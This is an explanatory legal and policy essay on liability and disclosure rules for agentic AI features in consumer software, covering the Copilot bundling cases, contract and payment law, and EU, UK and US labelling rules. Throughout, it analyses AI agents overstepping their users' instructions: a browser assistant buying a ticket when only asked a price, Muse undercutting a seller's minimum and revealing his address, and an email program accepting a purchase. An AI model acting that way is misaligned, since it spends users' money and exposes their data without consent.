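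The ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. According to Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Microsoft allegedly misled customers by telling them that they had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay more, and that their only alternative was to cancel. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plan to keep more people on the more expensive plans.

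Ten days after the case began, Microsoft apologised by email and offered refunds to almost three million Australians, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," the company said in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Eligible subscribers could switch to Classic and get money back. Those who did nothing stayed on the higher-priced Copilot plan, so people who had missed the earlier emails could lose out again if they missed this one.

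iTnews mentions a reported maximum of A$175 million in refunds. That seems high. If all 2.7 million subscribers had the annual Personal plan and every one of them switched, a year's difference would come to A$135 million. The court could impose a larger sum as a penalty. For each breach, the maximum is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained, or, if nobody can work out the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the period.

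Two European authorities later opened investigations, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) on 26 June 2026 and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 27 July. In Britain, the price of the Personal plan rose by £25 a year (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Microsoft let existing subscribers use Copilot at no extra charge until their renewal date and then moved them to the more expensive plan unless they objected.

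None of this had led to a ruling by the summer. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, written just after the British announcement, treats the Australian and Italian matters as ongoing. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), schedules evidence gathering for the rest of 2026 and cautions against assuming that Microsoft broke the law.

Slaughter and May note that the CMA can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, but it is less clear whether it could do so here. The CMA's case page cites an older law, Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, under which it has to ask a court for an order. It may cite the older law because Microsoft started the changes in January 2025, three months before the CMA's new powers took effect.

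The Italian investigation comes closest to addressing whether users delegate tasks to software without knowing it. The Italian Competition Authority is concerned that Microsoft may not have made it clear enough that it had added AI services at all. It also suspects that the way Microsoft communicated the change was an "aggressive practice" that unduly restricted people's freedom to choose. The other two authorities focus on whether customers knew about the cheaper plan.

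All three cases concern what customers knew when they renewed. Copilot began editing files by default only in April 2026, so a customer who had never heard of the Classic plan paid more for a chatbot and later received an agentic feature too. The authorities have challenged only the payment, not what Copilot did afterwards.

If Microsoft had added Copilot to every plan at no extra charge, subscribers would not have paid more or missed a discount. The ACCC could still have objected if Microsoft had told people they must accept Copilot when they could refuse it, but it would have struggled to show that 2.7 million people were worse off.

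### Gemini in Gmail

*Thele v. Google*, a private lawsuit filed in federal court in California in November 2025, concerns privacy rather than price. The plaintiff alleges that Google secretly switched on Gemini for users of Gmail, Chat and Meet that October. According to the complaint, users could previously choose whether to turn it on, but now had to find a privacy setting to turn it off. Until they did, Google could allegedly go through their whole history of emails and attachments.

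These are allegations. Around the same time, Google responded to similar claims spreading online, saying that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use the contents of Gmail to train Gemini.

The plaintiff relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping and eavesdropping that requires everyone taking part in a confidential conversation to consent. If a court decided that an assistant reading a mailbox was eavesdropping, the mailbox owner's consent would not be enough. That would matter to people like Ruth's sister, who never used the email program or saw a settings page.

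That is far from certain. Email programs have processed messages automatically for decades, and Google can argue that software run by a user's own mail provider on her behalf isn't an outsider listening in. Even a complete victory for the plaintiff would settle only whether Gemini may read the messages. This law would not cover a feature that read them lawfully and then sent a foolish reply.

### When the feature is free and the data stays put

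Apart from Goldstein's award, these cases were about money or data. The authorities could add up the charges or list the data a company had collected, then order it to refund the money or destroy the data. Ruth's program costs her nothing extra and her provider already held her mail, so if the program tells the plumber yes when she would have said no, the provider has no charge to refund and no new data to delete.

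An American authority could still argue deception if the provider had given the feature a vague name or mentioned it only in the terms. If the notice was honest and prominent, the authority would have to argue unfairness and show substantial injury. Under FTC policy since 1980, substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health and safety, and distress alone is ordinarily not enough. Even in the Vizio case, which involved secret tracking in millions of homes, the acting head of the FTC, Maureen Ohlhausen, thought the agency needed to "examine more rigorously" what counts as substantial injury where information is concerned, as Morales Gomez reports.

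The same policy covers small harms to many people. If a million users each spent ten minutes a month checking what their email program had sent, together they would lose about 167,000 hours a month. An authority could cite Judge Coughenour, who counted the time parents spent seeking refunds, though those parents had already lost money. The provider would reply with the hours its feature had saved, and would probably have better figures than the authority.

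The provider would also argue that people could have avoided the harm by using the off switch. Vizio had an off switch too, but the FTC still called the tracking unavoidable, because people don't look for a way to stop something they have no reason to suspect. This part of the Vizio case would help Ruth the most.

Regulators have so far done little about agentic features specifically. The CMA has issued guidance on agents, and its talks with Meta about Muse's British terms appear to be the closest any regulator has come to bringing a case. But the CMA did not detail the changes Meta made, so other providers can't tell which terms it would have challenged.

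## Who bears the loss when the feature does something the user did not want?

A consumer authority can make a company refund thousands of customers, but a person with one unwanted purchase usually has to get the money back himself. Sam, a hypothetical user in Ohio, wants to know what a good concert seat would cost. He types "good seat for the 14th, how much?" into his browser's assistant panel. The assistant finds a seat for $400 and buys it with the debit card Sam saved years ago so the browser could fill in forms. The ticket is non-refundable, and Sam did not know the assistant could buy things.

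Chrome's auto browse would normally show Sam a plan first and leave the payment to him, so either his browser has weaker safeguards than Chrome or its safeguards failed. He can try to recover the $400 from the seller, his bank, or the browser's provider.

### Can the seller keep the money?

The seller doesn't have to show that Sam decided to buy, even if Sam says he never agreed to. American law has provided for contracts made by software since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Act, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from the way people programmed and used the machines.

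It does have to show that the purchase counts as Sam's act, which lawyers call attribution. Under the Act, a person's acts include those of his "electronic agent". Despite the name, the drafters regarded it as a tool, and they started from the general rule that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. One of their examples is a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when it receives certain information about stock levels.

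The owner of that computer wanted it to order goods and chose the conditions, whereas Sam only asked a question. He could argue that he used the assistant to look up a price and that the purchase was not his act. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously instead of following preset instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition to them. But Sam started the assistant, and the order carried his name and card number, so most judges would probably treat it as his.

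The federal E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) raises the same question. A court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't define when an action is attributable, so Sam and the seller are again left arguing about state law.

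Section 10 of the Uniform Act lets individuals cancel some orders they make by mistake. If Sam had visited the seller's automated site himself and ordered two seats when he wanted one, he could cancel, provided the site had given him no chance to check or correct the order. He would have to tell the seller promptly and follow its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and he must not have used them. The seller couldn't remove this right in its terms. But section 10 covers an individual's own error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and here the software on Sam's side made the mistake.

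The Act leaves mistakes like that to the general law of contract. When only one party was mistaken, that party can usually cancel only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A seller who receives an order for one seat at the advertised price has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Courts have enforced much stranger bargains made by software. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading programs exchanged currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. The judges considered what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote his software, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. By that reasoning, a ticket seller that set up its sales system honestly can keep what an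 agent paid for a seat the user didn't want.

### Sam's cousin at the box office

Sam would have a better defence if he had sent his cousin to the box office only to ask the price and the cousin had bought the ticket. The cousin would have had no actual authority to buy it. The seller could hold Sam to the sale only if the cousin had apparent authority, meaning that Sam's words or actions had reasonably led the seller to believe the cousin could buy for him. Otherwise, the seller could usually claim its loss from the cousin, who had acted as Sam's agent without authority.

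Software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because an agent agrees to act for somebody, owes that person duties, and can be sued for breaking them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law of Agency*, a summary that US courts often follow, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Sam is worse off with the software than he would be with the cousin. A tool's actions tend to count as its user's, even if he wanted something else, and the tool has no money to pay for exceeding its instructions.

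A court could still apply apparent authority by analogy, but Sam would gain little. The seller saw his name, his card and perhaps an ordinary Chrome browser, so it reasonably thought Sam himself was buying. A limit he never stated can't protect him against a seller that had no way of knowing about it.

Ruth has a stronger argument about the £900 boiler part that her email program accepted. Apparent authority must come from something she did, but her provider switched the program on. The plumber would reply that he received a clear yes from the address she has used for ten years. If he has already ordered the part, a judge may well sympathise with him, since he is as innocent as she is.

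### Two sets of model rules

Newer rules focus more on actions that nobody expected. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can choose to adopt. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on a method of attribution. A surprising result alone does not change this.

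Sam could point out that he used the assistant to find a price. But UNCITRAL says in its guide that the user doesn't have to know about each operation, and that a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, and who benefited. Sam's provider decided that the assistant could buy things, but Sam got the concert ticket. For Ruth, who asked for nothing and received nothing she wanted, two of those factors point towards the provider.

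Article 8, which is optional, deals directly with unexpected actions. The seller can't rely on the purchase if Sam could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it. Sam has a good case on the first condition, though a clear notice from his provider would weaken it. He would lose on the second, because the seller neither knew nor should have known that he didn't expect the purchase of one seat. If the assistant had bought 400 seats, the seller should have suspected an error, and Sam would probably win.

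The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association of lawyers, goes further to protect consumers. Its fellows adopted model rules in April 2025, as announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes the main provisions. Article 6 requires a supplier to have the assistant seek confirmation or give the consumer a chance to object, or else to let the consumer opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when they depart from what he could reasonably expect. As the institute describes it, this test depends on the consumer's expectations, so Sam might escape the contract even though the seller had noticed nothing unusual.

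The seller might then have to absorb the loss. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern at the European Law Institute's webinar. She also questioned whether the rules really treat assistants as tools, since parts of the rules resemble the law of agency. Her point is a good one, because Article 22 gives Sam much the same protection he would have had with his cousin. Like the UN model, these rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them.

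For now, Sam probably can't make the seller return his $400. He can ask for a refund as a favour or try to resell the ticket. A European in his position would have the same difficulty, because the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date.

### Does the bank have to refund it?

A bank usually has to reimburse a customer for a payment he did not authorise. Regulation E sets the rules for American debit cards. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a customer who has lost a card owes at most $50 if he reports it within two business days of learning of the loss, and at most $500 if he takes longer but reports it within 60 days of the bank's statement. Sam's card was not lost or stolen, so if the payment was unauthorised and he reports it within those 60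 days, he would owe nothing, according to the federal examiners' summary. His share of the loss therefore depends mainly on whether he authorised the payment.

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and without any benefit to the consumer. But it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who offers to fetch a missing ingredient for dinner and also buys a few things for himself. If the consumer gave him the card for the errand, the exclusion covers the extra items too, and the consumer has to recover the money from the friend.

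This definition does not fit software well. A "person" under Regulation E is a human being or an organisation, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris. Sam loses whether he or his provider is treated as having initiated the payment. If the assistant is only his tool, he initiated the payment himself and it was not unauthorised. If his provider initiated it, the provider counts as a person because it is an organisation, and the bank will say that Sam furnished the provider with his card.

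Sam's best reply is that he never furnished his card to anyone to make payments. He stored the number so the browser could fill in forms he was going to submit. Similarly, a neighbour minding your spare key doesn't have permission to let guests into your house. Benton also notes that a bank can't hold a customer's negligence against him, even if he wrote his PIN on the card, so Sam shouldn't lose his protection for leaving a card number in a browser. He would have to leave the ticket unused, because otherwise the bank could say he had benefited from the purchase.

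Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) takes a stricter view. It says that if a consumer gives an agent credentials to authorise it to make payments, the law presumes that a payment is authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. This rule fits someone who deliberately set up a shopping agent better than it fits Sam. The difference could matter a great deal for features added to software that already stores people's cards.

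Commentators disagree about who is at risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E, as written, would leave consumers unable to dispute an agent's purchases, no matter where the mistake occurred, and recommends that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau update it. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly end up paying for agents' errors. It points out that banks must also correct an "incorrect" transfer. But Sam would struggle to call his transfer incorrect, because his bank sent exactly the $400 that the seller charged.

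### A different card or a different country

Sam would have a somewhat better chance with a credit card. Under Regulation Z's credit card rules, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the Truth in Lending Act lets a customer dispute a charge for goods or services that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If Sam rejects the ticket as soon as he sees the email, he can say that he never accepted it.

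The seller will say it delivered exactly what Sam's browser ordered. If Sam wins the dispute, the card network can reverse the payment (a chargeback), and the seller usually loses the money. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm DWT, predicts that disappointed customers will try returns and chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or a flight with too many connections.

In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders against some errors agents make when buying for them. The terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce* apply to its US credit cards and to agents registered with it. The customer has to authenticate a statement of what they want to buy, and the agent has to send that statement to American Express. If the purchase differs from the statement, the protection covers it once the customer has tried to return it, where a return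 is possible.

This would help a woman who asked for a seat in the stalls and got one in the balcony. It wouldn't help Sam, who didn't want to buy anything and so never authenticated an intention to buy. The scheme is generous to people who deliberately delegate a purchase that the agent gets wrong, but it leaves out those who don't know they have delegated one.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 and Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with his bank. For most online card payments, the bank must also check the customer's identity in two ways, such as by phone and fingerprint, and link the check to the amount and the payee. If Sam lived in Lyon, his phone would normally show him a request to pay €400 to a ticket seller.

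That request is a permission prompt that the browser's provider doesn't control. Sam would have learned from it, just in time, that his assistant was buying something. But if he had approved it without reading, he would have consented to the payment, and the bank would owe him nothing.

A bank may skip the check for some low-risk payments, up to €500 in the EU if its fraud rate is low enough. Sam could then say that he never consented, and the bank would have to prove that he did. A record that someone used his card details is not necessarily enough. The bank would argue that entering those details counts as consent under its terms, and that software under his control entered them. If Sam won, he would get all his money back, because a customer bears none of the loss when his bank didn't require the check, unless he acted fraudulently.

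### Does the provider have to pay?

Sam's complaint is really about the browser. UNCITRAL's model law leaves him free to bring a claim against the browser's provider but contains no rules for such a claim, so he has to rely on his contract and on ordinary liability law. The provider will cite its terms in its defence.

Google tells users of auto browse that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". This could mean that a seller will treat the user as the buyer, which is probably true. It could also mean that the user can't claim anything from Google, even when Gemini ignored a clear instruction. The sentence is on a help page, so Google would have to show that it is part of the contract before relying on it against such a claim.

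Suppose a provider does include such a sentence in its terms, and it applies to Sam. In the EU, the *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)* protects consumers against unfair standard terms that they had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a customer's rights when the company performs the contract badly. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and if a term is ambiguous, the reading that favours him prevails.

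A clause that made Sam pay for every mistake would be open to challenge. He can't inspect the software or change how it interprets a question, and the clause would hold him as responsible for a plain malfunction as for his own vague request. The provider could say that it warned users clearly, gave them a Stop button, and charged far too little to insure everything they might buy. Those points are fair when a user asked for a ticket and got a poor seat, but much less persuasive when the user asked only for a price.

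British law is similar. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can't use its terms to avoid responsibility for paid-for digital content that is unfit for its purpose. American courts have less power over such terms. They can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but that usually requires both an unfair process and a harsh result, and they often uphold limits on liability for financial loss. Negligence law wouldn't help Sam much either, since it seldom compensates people who have lost only money.

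To recover his $400, Sam would still have to show that the provider broke a promise or a duty, even if the clause were struck out. His claim would be strongest if the provider had promised that the browser would ask before buying anything. Meta makes this kind of promise about purchases by Muse. A user who relied on it could argue that Meta misdescribed its product, regardless of its terms about mistakes.

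### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore can't defend itself by saying that the assistant chose to buy the ticket by itself and that nobody at the company could have known.

The law doesn't make the provider automatically liable. Sam still has to prove his case, and the provider can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that the loss was unforeseeable, or that Sam was partly to blame. AB 316 also applies to people who use AI. If Sam's assistant had cancelled a stranger's booking and the stranger sued Sam under California law, Sam couldn't defend himself by saying that the assistant had acted on its own.

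The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms. An update that substantially modifies an older program can bring it under the new rules, which matters for agentic features because many of them arrive in updates.

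But the directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so Sam can't use it to recover the $400 his assistant spent. If the assistant had permanently deleted his family photographs, he might have a claim for what that cost him.

### When an airline's own chatbot was wrong

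Articles about AI mistakes often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as if it had settled who pays. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept applications after the journey, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay him the difference.

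Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, found this remarkable because the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the tribunal held that Air Canada had negligently misled Moffatt, who had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to about C$812.

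Air Canada's chatbot dealt with a customer on the airline's behalf, just as Sam's assistant dealt with the ticket seller on Sam's behalf. If *Moffatt* means that people answer for the software they use to deal with others, the seller can cite it against Sam. British regulators likewise hold businesses responsible for agents that deal with their customers.

However, Sam can use the case against his provider if the assistant misled him. Suppose it had told him "I'll just check the price" and then bought the ticket. The provider's software would have given a customer false information about the provider's service, which is close to what happened to Moffatt. The tribunal's decision binds no other court, but other courts could readily apply its reasoning. The case helps Sam less if the assistant said nothing before buying.

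### The $100 that Muse offered to give up

Matt Robb was selling an item when Muse apparently told a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price. Grantham-Philips doesn't report that he sold it for that amount, so he may have lost nothing, but the buyer could have agreed to the lower price.

Much would depend on the exact words. "He might take $200" only invites the buyer to make an offer, which Robb could still refuse. "You can have it for $200" is probably an offer, and the buyer's acceptance would complete the contract. Ontario, where Robb lives, has a law similar to the American one on contracts made through electronic agents.

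Unlike Sam, Robb had stated his limit by setting a minimum price, but he had told only Muse. The buyer saw a message from Robb's account with a lower price, which is normal on Facebook Marketplace. Neither apparent authority nor UNCITRAL's Article 8 would be likely to release Robb, unless the price was so low that the buyer must have realised something was wrong.

No bank could help him, because no unauthorised payment left his account. He would just receive $100 too little. In practice, though, he would be better placed than Sam, because he could apologise and keep the item, and few buyers would go to court over $100. Sam has already paid, so he has to start a dispute.

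Robb would have a stronger case against the provider than Sam would. He gave a precise instruction and Meta has acknowledged the error, so Meta couldn't plausibly say he had been vague. But his loss would still be purely financial, so the new EU directive wouldn't cover it even if he lived in Europe. A claim would therefore depend on Meta's terms and the contract law that applies to them.

The disclosure of Robb's address is harder to fit into any of these claims. A late-night visit from a stranger can frighten someone badly without causing a loss that a court could easily calculate. Robb had also pressed "always allow", which Meta could use to defend itself over the disclosure but not over the price.

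### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Economists who study liability often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. The case for choosing the provider is that it can protect every user with one change to the software. It sees mistakes across millions of users, whereas Sam sees only his own. It can also spread the cost of the remaining mistakes over all its customers, which hurts less than one customer losing $400.

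To estimate roughly what adding a prompt before each purchase might achieve, suppose a browser's assistant makes ten million purchases a year, averaging $400. Assume users take eight seconds to answer each prompt, value their time at $20 an hour, and catch 60% of the mistakes. The eight seconds and the 60% are close to the results of Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant, and the other figures are invented.

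| Share of purchases that are mistakes | Total cost of the mistakes | Losses the prompt prevents | Value of users' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $4 million | $2.4 million | $440,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $800,000 | $480,000 | $440,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $440,000 |

The prompt is worth the time if more than about one in 5,400 purchases is a mistake when each purchase is $400, or more than about one in 270 when each is $20. A provider that had to pay for mistaken purchases would have a good reason to find out how often its own product makes them, and to ask before buying concert tickets but perhaps not before buying a tube of toothpaste. If users bear the loss, the provider has much less reason to find out, and Sam can't add the prompt himself.

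One reason to make the user bear the loss is that only he knows what he wanted. The provider can't know what Sam meant, and many people who type "good seat for the 14th" do want a ticket. The user can also easily write a clearer instruction, watch the task, or give the assistant a card with a low limit. If the provider always paid, some people would take less care, and others would buy a ticket, change their minds and claim that they had only wanted the price. Careful customers would then cover those losses through higher subscription prices.

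Participants at the European Law Institute's webinar discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid such risks. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the institute's rules for adding legal certainty but cautioned that some may be too rigid and discourage innovation. Tang also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. The burden would be heaviest for small companies, since a few large claims could cost them more than they earn from the feature.

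These objections are strongest when the user knew he was delegating a purchase. Someone who asks an agent to buy "a good seat" and dislikes the one it chooses should probably keep the ticket, because he accepted some risk when he left the choice open. The objections are weak in Sam's case, because he couldn't set a spending limit for a function he had never heard of and had no reason to watch an assistant he thought was looking up a price. False claims are a real problem, but the provider has a record of what the user typed, which would expose many of them.

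Robb took the obvious precaution of setting a minimum price, so he could have done little more to prevent that mistake except negotiate the sale himself. Meta was much better placed to prevent it, for instance by having ordinary software block any message offering less than the seller's minimum.

The seller could prevent some losses too. A theatre that let buyers cancel within an hour would lose little if it could still sell the seat, and Sam would have had time to see the confirmation email. But the assistant brings the seller at most a sale it might have made anyway, and the seller usually can't tell a mistaken order from an intended one. Making the seller pay would protect Sam, but it would give the provider little reason to change its decision to let the assistant buy things without asking.

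## What would agent labels require, and would they work?

Sam lost $400 because he didn't know that his browser's assistant could buy things. A sentence on his screen saying so might have prevented the loss, and would have cost much less than a dispute with the seller, the bank or the provider. Governments have begun to write rules about such notices, but most of the rules would help people other than Sam.

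A user-facing label tells the user that a feature acts on their behalf. An outward-facing label tells other people, or websites, that they are dealing with an agent. When Muse sold Matt Robb's keyboard, Robb needed a user-facing label. His buyer needed an outward-facing one, because Muse's message "Yep, I'm here!" gave him every reason to think that a man was at home. If Muse had signed its messages as an AI, the buyer would have known he was dealing with an agent, but Robb would have been just as surprised.

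### What Article 50 already requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious or the law authorises the system for police work. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

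The EU postponed one part of Article 50. The European Commission (2026) announced that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the text, images and sound they generate. That delay has ended, and it never applied to the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they explain how the duty applies to agents. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whom the agent will meet, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. One example is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. The Commission approved the text in July and planned to adopt it formally once the translations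 were ready (European Commission, 2026).

Under these guidelines, the first two versions of Ruth's email program need no outward-facing label, because she reviews each reply and sends it herself. The provider could make the same argument about the third version, in which she presses "Confirm", but only if she actually reviews the replies, since the possibility of human review isn't enough. The fourth version answers the plumber while she is asleep, so its reply should include a notice that it comes from an AI acting for Ruth. The provider is responsible for that notice, and Ruth has no such duty because she uses the program privately.

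Article 50 does less for Ruth herself. Under the guidelines, agents should disclose themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when the user authorises something or receives a report. The guidelines also recommend reminders where people need "awareness and control over the actions of AI agents". A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". But the disclosure is mainly that the software is an AI. The man who told Copilot that his paragraph was too long already knew that, but he didn't know Copilot could edit the file. Ruth gave no instruction and authorised nothing, so there was no key step at which her program would have had to disclose itself.

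The guidelines also mention that consumer law may require a company to describe a service's AI functions before the customer signs a contract. That helps people choosing a new product, but not Ruth, who chose hers ten years ago.

### A compulsory choice of autonomy

A newer EU proposal would do more for users. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

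Article 26 of the proposal covers companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by the law firm William Fry, consumers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a maximum price, for example), or none. They could change this choice at any time. Before asking them to confirm a contract, the agent would have to give them key information about it, including the price and the trader's identity. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the company would also have to send them a record of their choice in a form they can keep.

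If Sam lived in Lyon, this would probably have saved him, because he would have had to see a screen about purchases to choose when to confirm them. He might still have clicked through it without reading, but he would have been much more likely to learn that the assistant could buy things than he would from a help page.

Whether and when a user sees the choice depends on what "first use" means. Suppose a browser's assistant has answered questions for a year and then gains the ability to book restaurants. If first use means the first time it could make a contract, the man who asked about a table for four would see the choice just before he needed it. If it means the first time he opened the assistant, he might never see it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the software to offer the choice again whenever it gains a new power.

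Article 26 also covers only contracts, so it wouldn't apply to Copilot editing a report or to the calendar assistant that cancelled four meetings. It would apply when Ruth's program agreed to buy a £900 boiler part, but probably not when it told the plumber about her sister's illness. Its effect on Robb is harder to predict. Muse made a contract for him, but he was the seller, and the information an agent must show before a contract suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of buyers.

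Article 26 is strictest about conflicts of interest. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has opted out of all confirmations. Dolejš says that law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, sees this rule as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

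Requiring confirmation as well as disclosure is sensible, because disclosure alone can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and a software company might reason the same way.

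### Britain, America and Asia

Britain has no separate law on labelling agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) applies existing consumer law to businesses that use agents with their customers. A business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. It is as responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee.

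That guidance mostly concerns a company's own agents, such as one that handles refunds. It is less clear about an agent that the customer uses to deal with others. The CMA also published a research paper that day, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which looks further ahead. It observes that most consumer AI has so far supported decisions, leaving the user to coordinate and act. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) lists dark patterns among the risks that the CMA paper considers greater when software acts autonomously. The general duty to give people the information they need for a decision could cover a new power added to an existing product, but the guidance doesn't set out what a notice about that power should contain.

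American laws on disclosure mostly deal with bots that people might mistake for humans. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. A law like this would hardly have helped Robb's buyer, since nobody seems to have meant to deceive him. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when someone clearly asks. Some licensed professionals there must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law covers any business using a chatbot that might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, whether or not the business means to deceive anyone.

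The AI Labeling Act of 2023, a bill in Congress, would have required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and AI-generated content to carry a disclosure. It lapsed when that Congress ended. Even if it had passed, Sam would have learned only that his assistant was an AI.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to what Sam needed. It recommends that organisations tell people that they are using an agent, what actions it can take and what data it can reach. But the framework is voluntary and written for organisations that deploy agents, so a browser company can ignore it without penalty.

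In China, the dispute over phone agents has been about permission from app developers as well as users. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant, Doubao, could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping as a person would. WeChat and other large apps soon restricted it. Voluntary standards from Chinese industry associations had already called for double authorisation, in which both the user and the app's developer agree before an agent acts inside the app. This gives the developer a veto and requires the agent to identify itself, since a developer can't agree to an agent it doesn't know about.

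| Rule | Who has to act | What triggers it | What people learn | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | An AI deals directly with a person | That it is an AI and, under the guidelines, for whom it acts | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Company offering the agent to consumers | First use of software that can make contracts | That they must choose when to confirm; any conflict of interest | Up to 6% of turnover if the Commission brings the case | Proposed |
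| UK guidance | Business using an agent with customers | Not knowing might affect customers' decisions | That they are dealing with AI | Up to 10% of turnover | Guidance on existing law |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to sell or to influence votes | Intent to mislead | That it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation, under unfair competition law | In force since 2019 |
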